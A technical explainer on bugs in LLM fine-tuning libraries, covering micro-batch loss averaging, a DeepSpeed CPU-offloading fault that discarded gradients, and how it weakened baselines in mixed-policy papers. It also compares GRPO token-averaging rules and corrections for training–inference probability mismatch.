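The objection fails because the faulty code doesn't weight examples equally either, unless each micro-batch contains only one. With eight examples per micro-batch, a token's weight depends on the lengths of the other seven examples. Doubling the micro-batch size on a larger GPU changes the objective again, even though the hyperparameters listed in the paper stay the same. Daniel Han replied similarly in the thread that training on a full batch weights tokens equally, and that accumulation is supposed to reproduce full-batch training.

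Equal weight per example should therefore be opt-in. Fireworks AI, which sells model training as a service, offers it that way. Its `grad_accumulation_normalization` setting divides by the number of loss tokens by default, but users can choose a mean per sequence instead.

### Where the averaging fault persisted

The October 2024 fix reached only software that used Hugging Face's trainer and passed the count along. verl corrected its SFT loss in November 2025. In April 2026, Limozin and colleagues still found the fault in OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory.

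They submitted a repair to OpenRLHF. In the faulty version, each GPU takes the mean loss over its own response tokens. The repaired version has each GPU compute the sum $S_k$ of its token losses and then adds up the token counts of all $D$ GPUs to get a total $N$. Each GPU's loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_k = D \cdot \frac{S_k}{N} .$$

The factor $D$ is necessary to cancel the division by $D$ that occurs when the distributed optimiser later averages the gradients over the GPUs. Without it, every gradient would be too small by a factor of $D$, though AdamW would mask most of the effect.

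The news list on OpenRLHF's project page runs to September 2026 and doesn't mention a change to the SFT loss. The page documents an option for averaging the RL loss by token or by sequence. For SFT, OpenRLHF's *Supervised & Preference Training (SFT / RM / DPO)* gives an example command and a list of flags but doesn't explain how the loss is averaged, so there is no statement for the code to contradict. The example turns on packing, which should make the token counts of the micro-batches more even, but the prompts inside each packed sequence still vary in length, and their tokens don't count toward the loss.

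Some other projects have dealt with the problem openly. NVIDIA's *Loss functions in NeMo RL* explains it with a batch of 16 tokens split into 10 and 6. (In the printed formula, the second sum mistakenly starts at token 10 instead of token 11, so token 10 appears twice.) In open-instruct, the Allen Institute for AI's training code, a pull request by hamishivi corrected the GRPO trainer's averaging across both GPUs and accumulation steps.

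### How DeepSpeed lost part of the gradient

The offloading fault has nothing to do with averages: part of a correct gradient goes missing on its way to the optimiser.

DeepSpeed's ZeRO scheme saves memory by dividing the data structures used in training among the GPUs. Stage 1 divides the optimiser's data, and stage 2 also divides the gradients. Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight and normally a full-precision copy of the weight as well, which comes to about 84 GB for a model with 7 billion weights. Users without this much GPU memory can configure DeepSpeed to keep the optimiser's data in main memory and run the optimiser on the CPU. This is called CPU offloading, and it requires DeepSpeed to move gradients from the GPU to the CPU.

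In September 2024, DeepSpeed's *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload* corrected `micro_step_id`, a counter the code uses to recognise the first micro-batch. With four micro-batches, the counter had run from 1 to 4 in the first update and from 0 to 3 in every later one. The same change introduced the fault by incorrectly revising the condition for copying gradients to main memory.

The code is meant to copy the first micro-batch's gradient from the GPU to a buffer in main memory. For each later micro-batch, it should add the buffer's contents to that micro-batch's gradient on the GPU, then copy the new total back to the buffer. After the last micro-batch, it should copy the total from the GPU to where the optimiser reads it.

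The 2024 version put the copy to the buffer in an `else` branch that ran only when `micro_step_id` was 0. For later micro-batches the code still did the addition, but it never stored the result. The buffer held the first gradient throughout, and each new micro-batch started from there. With four micro-batches whose gradients are $g_1$ to $g_4$, the steps look like this:

| Micro-batch | Buffer afterwards, faulty | GPU total, faulty | Buffer and GPU total, repaired |
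|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $g_1$ | $g_1$ | $g_1$ |
| 2 | $g_1$ | $g_1 + g_2$ | $g_1 + g_2$ |
| 3 | $g_1$ | $g_1 + g_3$ | $g_1 + g_2 + g_3$ |
| 4 | $g_1$ | $g_1 + g_4$ | $g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4$ |

In their walkthrough of the code, Limozin and colleagues write that only the first micro-batch's gradient reached the optimiser, but in their abstract they write that the intermediate gradients were lost. The table is based on DeepSpeed's current source code with the fix removed, and it supports the abstract. The final copy to the optimiser comes from the GPU, where the last gradient has just been added to the first. If that reading is right, the faulty code works correctly with two micro-batches but loses half of the gradient with four and seven eighths with sixteen.

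The severity of the fault depends on the number of GPUs. Limozin and colleagues tested it on one machine with four GPUs and a batch of 64, or 16 examples per GPU. If each GPU processed one example at a time, 8 of the 64 examples influenced each update. Over three passes through the data, with a new random order each time, only about a third of the examples would have influenced the model at all. On sixteen GPUs, the same batch would take four micro-batches per GPU, and half of the examples would influence each update.

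Runs with the fault looked normal. The GPU computes the logged loss from every micro-batch, including those whose gradients the fault then discards. Adam rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so the updates didn't become much smaller, only noisier. The best clue was a gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) well below its correct value. But the norm varies with the model, the data and the batch size, and a user who always trains with offloading has nothing to compare it with.

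The repair moves the copy out of the `else` branch so that it runs after every micro-batch. It entered DeepSpeed in April 2026, about nineteen months after the fault. According to DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, someone had pointed out the problem in a comment on the 2024 change. Someone skimming a list of changes could mistake the repair for a correction to a logged statistic because of its title, but the description is clearer. It compares four runs, of which the last three agree: offloaded with the fault, offloaded with the repair, DeepSpeed without offloading, and verl with a PyTorch optimiser that doesn't involve DeepSpeed.

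About two weeks after that repair, DeepSpeed's *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step* corrected a similar fault in nearby code. The fault affected programs that set the number of accumulation steps to 1 but compute several gradients per update by hand. The offloading code kept only the last gradient. In a test with a small three-layer network, the weights differed from those in a run without offloading by up to 0.002, twice the learning rate. After this fix, they differed by less than a hundred-millionth. The change also added a test that would catch the 2024 fault if it returned.

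In another case, DeepSpeed versions 0.18.6 to 0.18.10 left the last micro-batch out of the average over GPUs. With 8 GPUs and 4 accumulation steps, the resulting bias is 22 percent of the gradient, according to the formula in the bug description. Limozin and colleagues used version 0.18.9, but their repaired runs matched verl, so this fault probably didn't affect their setup.

### Five methods and their baselines

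The offloading fault could affect any library that uses DeepSpeed's ZeRO stage 1 or 2 with an offloaded optimiser. Limozin and colleagues examined its effects in one area of research, mixed-policy training for mathematical reasoning.

The standard way to train a reasoning model is SFT on worked solutions from a stronger model, followed by RL with a program that checks the final answers. Mixed-policy methods combine the two by showing the model expert solutions during RL. The rationale is that a model learns little from hard problems through RL, because it almost never writes a correct solution that could earn a reward, while SFT teaches it only to imitate. Combining them might give the benefits of both. Limozin and colleagues compared five such methods, all using the same 46,000 training problems.

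| Method | How it combines expert solutions with RL | Source of its SFT baseline |
|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | Places expert solutions among the model's own rollouts in GRPO | OpenRLHF with an offloaded optimiser |
| ReLIFT | Alternates RL with SFT on problems the model fails to solve | LLaMA-Factory, configuration unreleased |
| SRFT | Adds an SFT loss and an RL loss in every batch | Own run with a low learning rate |
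| Prefix-RFT | Gives the model the start of an expert solution to continue | Taken over from LUFFY |
| HPT | Uses SFT when all rollouts for a problem fail, and GRPO otherwise | Not described in detail |

The mixed-policy methods run in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed. LUFFY trained its SFT baseline separately in OpenRLHF, with ZeRO stage 2 and an offloaded optimiser. The offloading fault therefore weakened only the baseline, which gave the new method an advantage. A fault in code shared by both would normally lower both scores and leave the ranking roughly intact.

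Early versions of verl also had the averaging fault, so it was less one-sided. Limozin and colleagues corrected it in their own versions of LUFFY and ReLIFT before making any comparisons.

The evidence against the five baselines is uneven. For LUFFY, both the library and the settings are known, and Prefix-RFT inherits the problem by reusing LUFFY's numbers. The case against ReLIFT assumes that its unreleased configuration used offloading, and the case against HPT assumes that it followed earlier work closely enough to inherit the fault. SRFT's baseline was weak for a different reason. The abstract's claim that two bugs caused faulty baselines in "numerous" papers is somewhat stronger than this evidence supports.

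### Repairing OpenRLHF one fault at a time

Limozin and colleagues measured the damage by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, on the shared dataset. The solutions in the dataset come from DeepSeek-R1, and the dataset's creators had removed any that were wrong or longer than 8,192 tokens. All versions used a batch size of 64, a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and three passes through the data. Each version ran three times with different random seeds. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over those runs, as an average of five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

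| SFT version | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both faults | 48.3 ± 0.8 |
| Averaging repaired | 49.1 ± 0.9 |
| Offloading repaired | 53.4 ± 0.4 |
| Both repaired | 54.0 ± 0.2 |
| verl | 53.8 ± 0.1 |

The offloading fault cut the score by about five points, many times more than variation between seeds could explain. Repairing both faults raised the score on AIME 2024, a difficult competition for American school students, from 25.8 to 34.9. With both repairs, OpenRLHF matched verl, whose SFT code other developers had written separately, in score, loss curve and gradient norm. This is the strongest part of the study, since a mistaken repair would be unlikely to match on all three.

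The evidence for the averaging repair is weaker. On its own, the repair added 0.8 points, which is no larger than the standard deviation of either group of three runs. On top of the offloading repair it added 0.6, which is suggestive at best. The training curves are better evidence that the averaging fault affected training. Repairing it made the loss much less jumpy, whereas repairing the offloading shifted the whole curve and restored the gradient norm. The averaging fault is real, but this experiment doesn't show that it matters much for the finished model.

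### The corrected comparison

Limozin and colleagues then added the second stage, 500 steps of RL with a variant of GRPO, again with three seeds from start to finish. They reran LUFFY and ReLIFT once each and took the other methods' scores from the original papers. The mathematics column below averages six benchmarks, and the next column averages three tests of science and general knowledge. The last column repeats the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, on the five mathematics benchmarks for which every method has a score.

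| Method | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, other subjects | Llama, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| Corrected SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| SRFT, published | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| HPT, published | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| Prefix-RFT, published | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| LUFFY, published | 50.1 | 57.8 | – |
| LUFFY, rerun | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT, rerun | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |

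(The corrected SFT model has 52.2 here and 53.8 in the previous table because the two averages cover different benchmarks.)

SFT followed by RL beats the best mixed-policy method on mathematics by 3.8 points with Qwen and by 22.2 with Llama. Corrected SFT without RL beats LUFFY and Prefix-RFT with Qwen, and all five mixed-policy methods with Llama. These results largely undermine the original claim that mixing SFT and RL is better than running one after the other, although the size of the sequential approach's advantage is much less certain.

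The Qwen margin compares scores from different laboratories, and nobody reran SRFT's mixed-policy training. This could matter a great deal, because LUFFY's rerun scored 3.8 points below its published result, and the headline margin is also exactly 3.8 points. Random variation may explain some of that gap, since there was only one rerun, but its size suggests that something in the training or evaluation setup also differed. If the new evaluation was simply stricter, the corrected pipeline would score even higher under the original conditions. If the rerun failed to reproduce LUFFY properly, its low score is weak evidence about the method. The claim that the standard pipeline is better doesn't depend on the reruns, however, because 57.0 is also above every published score.

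Some of the 57.0 may come from a better RL stage, which used several refinements of GRPO from 2025 papers, including a different clipping range and token-level averaging. The stepwise repair covers only SFT, and Limozin and colleagues give no table of benchmark scores for RL that starts from the faulty SFT model. They do report that RL from the corrected model starts with a higher reward and ends with a higher score.

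Differences in compute also complicate the comparison. All the methods had 500 RL steps, but the compute per step varies between them, and the standard pipeline needs SFT first. By the study's own formula, which assumes a response length of 4,200 tokens, the full pipeline uses about $14.5 \times 10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, compared with $6.65 \times 10^{19}$ for LUFFY and $8.76 \times 10^{19}$ for ReLIFT. Its score of 57.0 therefore took roughly twice as much compute as LUFFY. But Limozin and colleagues also tested a short version with 50 RL steps and a higher learning rate. It scored 55.6 on mathematics, still better than every published mixed-policy result, and used $3.63 \times 10^{19}$ operations, fewer than either LUFFY or ReLIFT. For anyone deciding how to train a model, the short version's result is probably more useful than the 57.0.

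The Llama comparison mixes results from two prompt templates. Earlier papers gave Llama a short, simplified template because it could not follow the long instructions they used for Qwen. Limozin and colleagues used the long template for both models and found that Llama followed it without trouble after proper SFT. They suggest that undertrained SFT caused the earlier difficulty. That is plausible, but the comparison is still not clean, because the published scores for SRFT, Prefix-RFT and HPT come from the short template, while the reruns of LUFFY and ReLIFT use the long one. The long template may handicap methods that begin RL without a separate SFT stage. Both reruns began with almost no reward and never got above 30 percent in training, while RL after SFT started at about 60 percent. A different template could narrow the 22-point gap considerably, but it seems unlikely to close it.

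SRFT trained its SFT baseline with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, a tenth of the value in the other papers, and with a batch twice as large. When Limozin and colleagues used those settings in verl, with neither fault present, SFT scored 48.3. With the usual settings, it scored 53.8. The poor choice of hyperparameters, which no repair to a library would have revealed, thus lowered the SFT score by 5.5 points, almost as much as the two software faults together. With the better baseline, SRFT's advantage over SFT falls from 7.6 points to 2.1.

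SRFT also has the best score outside mathematics, 62.5 against 59.9 for the corrected pipeline. Most of the lead comes from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, where SRFT got 46.4 percent and the pipeline 40.6. The difference is about eleven questions, and SRFT's figure is a single published number, so the lead may not be real. The corrected SFT model scored only 24.6 percent on the same benchmark, about what guessing among four options would give, before the RL stage raised it to 40.6. SFT on expert solutions was clearly not sufficient outside mathematics, though the mathematics results alone might suggest that it nearly is.

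Limozin and colleagues didn't test whether mixed-policy training helps a model that has already had proper SFT, and they don't claim that it is useless. The original papers didn't report such a test either, since they presented their methods as a replacement for the two-stage recipe. The study covers only mathematics training and models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. It mentions that the SFT baselines for CHORD, UFT and SuperRL, among other methods, may need checking, but doesn't check them.

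None of the criticised groups appears to have published a reply. The Hugging Face page for the study by Limozin and colleagues had no comments in June 2026, about two months after the study came out. LUFFY could answer part of the criticism with fairly little effort by retraining its SFT baseline with the repaired DeepSpeed. ReLIFT would only need to release its configuration file to show whether offloading was on.

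## The GRPO loss: how tokens are averaged and whose probabilities are used

Averaging over micro-batches of unequal length is a fault because the result differs from the full-batch loss that the library is supposed to compute. The original GRPO loss also averages over responses of unequal length within a group, but the DeepSeekMath paper defines the loss that way. Several libraries have since adopted other averaging rules, so two runs labeled "GRPO" can give the same token very different weights.

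Most code also departs from the GRPO formula in the probability it divides by. The formula uses the probability with which the model sampled each token, but the code uses the training software's own estimate of that probability, even though a separate inference engine does the sampling.

### Three averaging rules

Let $\ell_{i,t}$ be the loss of token $t$ in response $i$, with the advantage and the clipping already included. A library can combine these values for a group of $G$ responses per response, per token or by a fixed constant $L$:

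$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{response}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t} \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i |o_i|}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t} \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{constant}} = \frac{1}{GL}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t}$$

The DeepSeekMath paper uses the per-response rule. The per-token rule comes from DAPO, an RL method from March 2025, and the fixed-constant rule comes from Dr. GRPO, released the same month. For example, a group might have one response of 10 tokens and one of 100, with the constant set to 200.

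| Rule | Weight of each token in the 10-token response | Weight of each token in the 100-token response | Long response's share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per response | 0.05 | 0.005 | 50% |
| Per token | 0.0091 | 0.0091 | 91% |
| Fixed constant | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 91% |

Within this group, the per-token and fixed-constant rules differ only by an overall factor. But if the next group has two responses of 10 tokens, the per-token rule gives each token a weight of 0.05, more than five times as much as before, while the fixed-constant rule still gives it 0.0025. AdamW largely cancels a constant factor, so the small weights under the fixed-constant rule do little harm, but it can't cancel the per-token rule's factor, which changes with every batch.

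The mathematics of RL favours the fixed constant. The gradient of the expected reward $R$ is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\Big[A \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\Big],$$

where $A$ is the reward minus a baseline, such as the group's mean reward. The sum over tokens is there because the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and nothing in the formula divides by the length. In IPO, the sum was the fault and the average was the repair. For anyone who wants to maximise expected reward, GRPO has the opposite problem.

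### Long wrong answers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue against the per-response rule in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. DeepSeek had trained its R1-Zero model with RL alone, and the model's responses grew steadily longer during training. Liu and colleagues argue that the loss formula may explain part of this growth, which many researchers took as a sign that the model was learning to reason.

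Suppose the two responses in the example are both wrong, in a larger group where some others are right. Both then have the same negative advantage. Under the per-response rule, training pushes down the probability of each token in the short response ten times as hard as in the long one, which favors long wrong answers over short ones. Among correct answers, the rule favors short ones, because training pushes up each of their tokens harder.

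Liu and colleagues also object to a second division in GRPO, by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With eight responses and a reward of 1 or 0, the standard deviation is 0.5 when four are correct and 0.33 when only one is. Dividing by it therefore gives the harder question about 1.5 times as much weight, and does the same for an easy question with seven correct responses.

Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", removes both divisions. In the main comparison, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, and evaluated it on five benchmarks. Responses grew longer with both methods as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off, which Dr. GRPO largely prevented. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the benchmarks substantially shorter. Accuracy was about the same, so the benefit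 is mostly that the model generates fewer tokens. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, the comparison doesn't show how much each removal contributes.

They also used Dr. GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model for 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs. The model solved 13 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems (43.3 percent), the best result for a model of its size at the time. This is weak evidence for the averaging rule because the recipe also had its own choice of training problems and prompt template.

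### Whether PPO code departed from PPO

GRPO is a simplified form of proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to estimate advantages. Liu and colleagues checked the PPO loss in TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. They report that all five divide the loss by response length, although the PPO formula doesn't, and that the code did so before GRPO existed. They suspect the habit carried over from pretraining, as Limozin and colleagues do for the SFT loss. This matters for the debate about R1-Zero because two of the five projects had reported that responses grew longer under PPO, whose formula has no length bias.

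Whether this is a gap between paper and code depends on which PPO formula is used for comparison. Liu and colleagues write PPO as a sum over the tokens of a response. The original 2017 PPO paper uses an average over time steps and doesn't specify how to average over responses of different lengths. NVIDIA's guide makes the same point about the GRPO formula, where the expectation sign leaves the averaging rule unspecified. The code departs from the policy gradient above, but it is hard to argue that it departs from the PPO paper.

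The claim also groups together different cases. verl documents per-token averaging as its default, which divides by the combined length of all responses and so does not favour long wrong answers over short ones within a batch. If verl's PPO code already worked this way in March 2025, it was biased only in the weaker sense that the divisor changes from batch to batch.

### What the libraries call each rule

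Four libraries document their averaging rules in some detail. One is ms-swift, a fine-tuning library from ModelScope, a Chinese platform for sharing models.

| Library | Per response | Per token | Fixed constant | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | `grpo` | `dapo`, `bnpo` | `dr_grpo` | `dapo`, since August 2025 |
| verl | `seq-mean-token-mean` | `token-mean` | `seq-mean-token-sum-norm` | `token-mean`, by version 0.4.0; no start date given |
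| ms-swift | `grpo` | `dapo`, `bnpo` | `dr_grpo` | None stated |
| NeMo-RL | `token_level_loss: false` | `token_level_loss: true` | None documented | None stated |

verl acknowledges that its default departs from the GRPO paper, and all of its GRPO example scripts use `token-mean`. Pan gives the date for TRL but can't give one for verl, because the study's catalogue lists verl's per-token rule only under a separate DAPO recipe. ms-swift's *Loss Types* describes `grpo` as the standard loss but doesn't say whether it is the default. The names in ms-swift match TRL's because, according to Pan, its RL trainers build on TRL.

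Some of these names are easy to misread. TRL's `GRPOTrainer` uses the `dapo` loss by default, not the one called `grpo`. The `dapo` option selects only DAPO's averaging rule. DAPO also recommends a higher upper clipping limit (0.28, where TRL has 0.2) and leaving truncated responses out of the loss, but the option applies neither.

In TRL, the `dr_grpo` option divides by the maximum response length, 256 tokens by default, instead of the actual length. TRL still divides by the standard deviation unless the user also sets `scale_rewards=False`. Hugging Face documents both options correctly but in different places. Someone who sets only `dr_grpo` gets one of Dr. GRPO's two changes, and might well report using the full method. verl's documentation avoids this by listing all the necessary settings together, although it leaves the fixed-constant mode out of its main list of averaging options.

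The micro-batch problem also occurs in TRL's documented `bnpo` option. `bnpo` divides by the number of tokens in the local batch (the responses that one GPU processes at once), so its token weights depend on the hardware, whereas `dapo` divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch. With one response per GPU, `bnpo` becomes the per-response rule, and the two weights in the example change from 0.0091 each to 0.05 and 0.005. Hugging Face notes this special case but also writes that results "may slightly vary" with the local batch size, which understates a tenfold difference in token weights.

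Hugging Face's page is also inconsistent about what the default achieves. DAPO's rule reduces length bias without removing it entirely, as noted in the explanation of the loss types, but according to the option list further down, the rule was introduced to eliminate the bias.

NeMo-RL guards against some of these errors. Two other RL methods that share the GRPO loss function each work with only one averaging rule, and the code rejects the wrong combination at the start instead of training on a different objective. But the option exists only for that loss function, and NVIDIA states that setting `token_level_loss` in an SFT configuration has no effect. According to the guide, switching the rule also changes the scale of the logged loss, so loss curves from before and after a switch aren't comparable.

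### When the choice matters

If all responses had the same length, the per-response and per-token rules would give the same loss, and the fixed-constant rule would differ from them only by a constant factor. The effect of the choice should therefore depend on how much response lengths vary, and the few available experiments are consistent with this.

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, tested the rules separately on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 with school-level word problems. One variant replaced only the length divisor with a constant, another was the full Dr. GRPO, and two others changed how the advantage uses the group's mean. Each variant ran for 80 steps with two random seeds. The four variants' mean scores ranged from 49.7 to 53.7 percent, and the two seeds of a single variant differed by up to 1.8 points. Dr. GRPO scored highest, with 52.9 and 54.4 percent,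 while standard GRPO scored 52.6 percent on the one seed Hou reports.

Hou concludes that the normalisation makes little difference at this scale. That seems right for Dr. GRPO compared with GRPO, where the gains of 0.3 and 1.8 points are no larger than the seed noise. It is less clear for the whole set of variants, since the gap between the best and worst is more than twice the largest gap between seeds. The experiment also left little room for any bias towards long answers to develop, because the mean response length in Hou's longer run with the standard loss rose only from about 107 to between 126 and 136 tokens.

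In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) found a case where the choice did matter. Training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the per-response rule was unstable, and wrong answers became much longer than correct ones, as Liu and colleagues would predict. The same rule was stable on a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

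They attribute the contrast to the spread of response lengths. At the start of training, the standard deviation of length among answers to the same prompt was 1.10 times the mean for the unstable model and 0.45 times the mean for the stable one. When lengths vary widely, the weights $1/|o_i|$ differ greatly within a group, and a few very short responses can dominate the update. The arithmetic is convincing, but the experiment is less conclusive because the runs on Qwen3-1.7B-Base were preliminary and probably also differed in numerical precision and maximum response length.

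The per-token rule has its own drawback, since a 1,000-token response counts 100 times as much as a 10-token one. DAPO's developers wanted this because, they argued, a model should learn more from a long, good solution, and training should penalise long stretches of gibberish in full. NVIDIA treats this as one result on one kind of task and recommends trying both settings.

### Whose probability is in the denominator

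An inference engine such as vLLM generates the rollouts, and separate training software such as PyTorch's FSDP or NVIDIA's Megatron computes the gradient. Even with the same weights, the two programs compute different probabilities for the same token because they add numbers in different orders and round after each addition.

For a given token, let $q$ be the inference engine's probability at the moment of sampling and $p$ the training software's probability for the same token under the same weights. The GRPO formula divides the current probability by the probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy that wrote the rollouts. Taken literally, that is $q$. Most code computes $p$ and divides by it instead. The two versions are related by

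$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{q} = \frac{\pi_\theta}{p}\cdot\frac{p}{q}.$$

The factor $\pi_\theta/p$ measures how far training has moved the policy since it generated the rollouts, and GRPO's clipping limits it. The usual code leaves out the factor $p/q$, which measures how much the two programs' probabilities differ. With TRL's default of one update per batch of rollouts, the loss divides the current probability by a frozen copy of itself, so that ratio is exactly 1 however large the difference between the programs.

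A line-by-line comparison of paper and code would probably miss this error, because both have a variable called "old" in the denominator and the error is in what that variable contains. verl's documentation now avoids the ambiguity by naming three policies: the one that generates the rollouts, the one used as the reference point for clipping, and the one being trained.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew attention to the problem on 5 August with an article titled *Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training*. Training is off-policy when the model learns from responses that a different policy wrote. Users believed that their training was on-policy, and its mathematics assumed so, but the policies in vLLM and FSDP were not quite the same, and for some tokens vLLM gave a probability of 1 where FSDP gave 0.

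Yao and colleagues first suspected vLLM and patched it. One problem was that the version they used couldn't return the adjusted probabilities it had sampled from, only those from the model's raw output. A library that tried to correct for $q$ would have received the wrong $q$.

### How far the engines disagree

The average difference is tiny. NVIDIA puts the typical divergence between the two distributions at about 0.001 and advises users to investigate anything higher. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) also finds a small average difference, but for a few tokens the difference can reach 1.0, the largest possible value.

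In an example from NVIDIA's own work, vLLM assigned a rare token a log-probability of about −5 (roughly 1 in 150), while Megatron assigned it about −15 (1 in 3.3 million), a probability about 22,000 times lower. When vLLM samples such a token, the uncorrected loss treats it as if the policy being trained had sampled it, although that policy would almost never do so.

The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. A rounding difference can change which sub-networks are chosen, after which the two programs compute different things. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared such a model with an ordinary one. The differences in the ordinary model stayed small and looked like rounding error. The mixture-of-experts model had many more extreme differences, which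 were more frequent when the two programs chose different sub-networks in more layers.

Users can monitor the disagreement between $p$ and $q$ in some libraries. NeMo-RL always logs the average of $p/q$, which should stay near 1. Swift's *training inference mismatch* describes an option that logs several measures of the disagreement without correcting for it.

### Truncated importance sampling

The standard correction is importance sampling, which multiplies each token's term in the loss by the missing factor $p/q$. If the inference engine samples a token twice as often as the training software would, each occurrence counts half. Truncated importance sampling, which Yao and colleagues proposed for this problem, puts an upper limit $C$ on the weight:

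$$J_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_t \min\!\left(\frac{p_{i,t}}{q_{i,t}},\, C\right) \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \bar{\rho}_{i,t}\hat{A}_i\big)$$

Here $J_i$ is the score of response $i$ without the KL penalty, and $\rho$ and $\bar{\rho}$ are the policy ratio before and after clipping, with $p$ in the denominator. With $C = 2$, a token with $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.2$ gets a weight of 0.5, and one with $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.1$ gets 2 instead of 3. The code has to treat the weight as a constant when differentiating.

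The limit introduces a small bias, but without it a few tokens can dominate the update. For a trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the error of the gradient estimate that was more than twenty times as high with exact weights as with no weights. Hou found a similar problem with unlimited weights when the mismatch came from outdated rollouts rather than disagreement between engines. In runs that made 32 updates on each batch of rollouts, weighting by the exact policy ratio without clipping scored 48.0 and 46.3 percent, no better than the 48.1 and 49.1 percent scored with no correction. Standard GRPO clipping restored the scores to 53.8 and 52.1 percent.

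Even the exact weight corrects only part of the mismatch. It adjusts for how each token was chosen given the text before it, but the inference engine also generated that earlier text. A full correction would multiply the ratios of all tokens in a response, so small differences would compound. If each of 1,100 tokens has a ratio of 1.001, the product is about 3.

Masking, which can apply to single tokens or to whole responses, is one alternative to a simple limit. Yu and colleagues propose another, a limit that depends on the token's probability:

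$$\min\!\left(\frac{p}{q},\ 1 + \lambda(1-p)\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strict the limit is. Their reason is that the ratio hides disagreements about confident predictions. They measure disagreement by how much the odds of the token differ between the two programs. If the training software's odds are three times the inference engine's odds in the other direction, so that the engine rates the token as less likely, the ratio is 2 for a token with $p = 0.5$ but only 1.02 for one with $p = 0.99$. A fixed limit of 2 would not affect the second token until the odds differed by a factor of 101.

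### Adoption and a mislabelled default

Libraries adopted truncated importance sampling unusually fast. By 22 August 2025, 17 days after publication, Yao and colleagues listed slime, verl, SkyRL, OAT and OpenRLHF as having added it. In October 2026, Pan found it in six of the seven RL libraries studied, and masked importance sampling also in six. Pan also found 48 public reports of failed training in these libraries' issue trackers and discussions. Users named the mismatch in 12 of them, more than any other specific cause. But among 13 technical reports on open models with at least 100 billion parameters, only the Ring-1T report mentions truncated importance sampling, and Ring-1T's developers chose masking after trying it.

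NeMo-RL offers the correction but leaves it off by default, to match what NVIDIA calls standard GRPO. This is consistent with the usual code, but the printed formula, read literally, requires the correction.

TRL turns on a correction when the user selects vLLM for generation. The prose in its documentation describes truncation, but the default is masking. One entry in the option list gives `sequence_mask` as the default, then also labels `token_truncate` as "default".

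With TRL's upper limit of 3, token-level truncation keeps every response and reduces the weight of a few tokens, while sequence-level masking discards any response whose ratio exceeds 3. If that ratio is the product of the token ratios, as in the usual definition, long responses are more likely to be discarded because small differences accumulate over more tokens. The correction could then introduce a length effect of its own, although nobody seems to have measured this in TRL.

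The wrong label has also reached the research literature. Pan's study, which is based on the code of seven libraries, records truncated importance sampling as TRL's default with vLLM. This matches the prose in the documentation but not the default setting, and it shows how easily a name can stay in use after what it refers to has changed.

### What the correction achieves

Strong evidence shows that the mismatch can damage training, but the evidence that truncation fixes this is mixed. Yao and colleagues report that truncation improved the training of Qwen2.5-32B, which is not a mixture-of-experts model. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, a later paper on the same work, reports that truncation stabilises training even when the inference engine runs at much lower numerical precision to save time.

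Yu and colleagues tested corrections on three mixture-of-experts models and five mathematics benchmarks. Their own method had the highest average on all three models, and every positive setting of $\lambda$ they tried beat the run without a correction. For very confident tokens, the limit $1 + \lambda(1-p)$ is so close to 1 that it reacts to rounding in the stored log-probabilities. A floor prevents this, but the printed formula does not include it. Without the floor, average accuracy fell from 34.8 to 29.0 percent.

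They also found that raising small weights to a minimum value reduces accuracy. TRL's truncation can apply such a minimum, and Hugging Face documents this addition to the original method. It is off by default, and this evidence supports leaving it off.

*Beyond Precision* (2026), however, reports that truncated and masked importance sampling sometimes only postponed a collapse. Nohara and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model twice with truncated importance sampling in BF16, a common number format with a wide range but few digits, and both runs diverged. When they switched to FP16, which uses the same memory but has more digits, the gap between the engines shrank substantially and training became stable, with or without the correction. One later FP16 run still failed after a sudden spike in the gap, but it succeeded when they repeated it.

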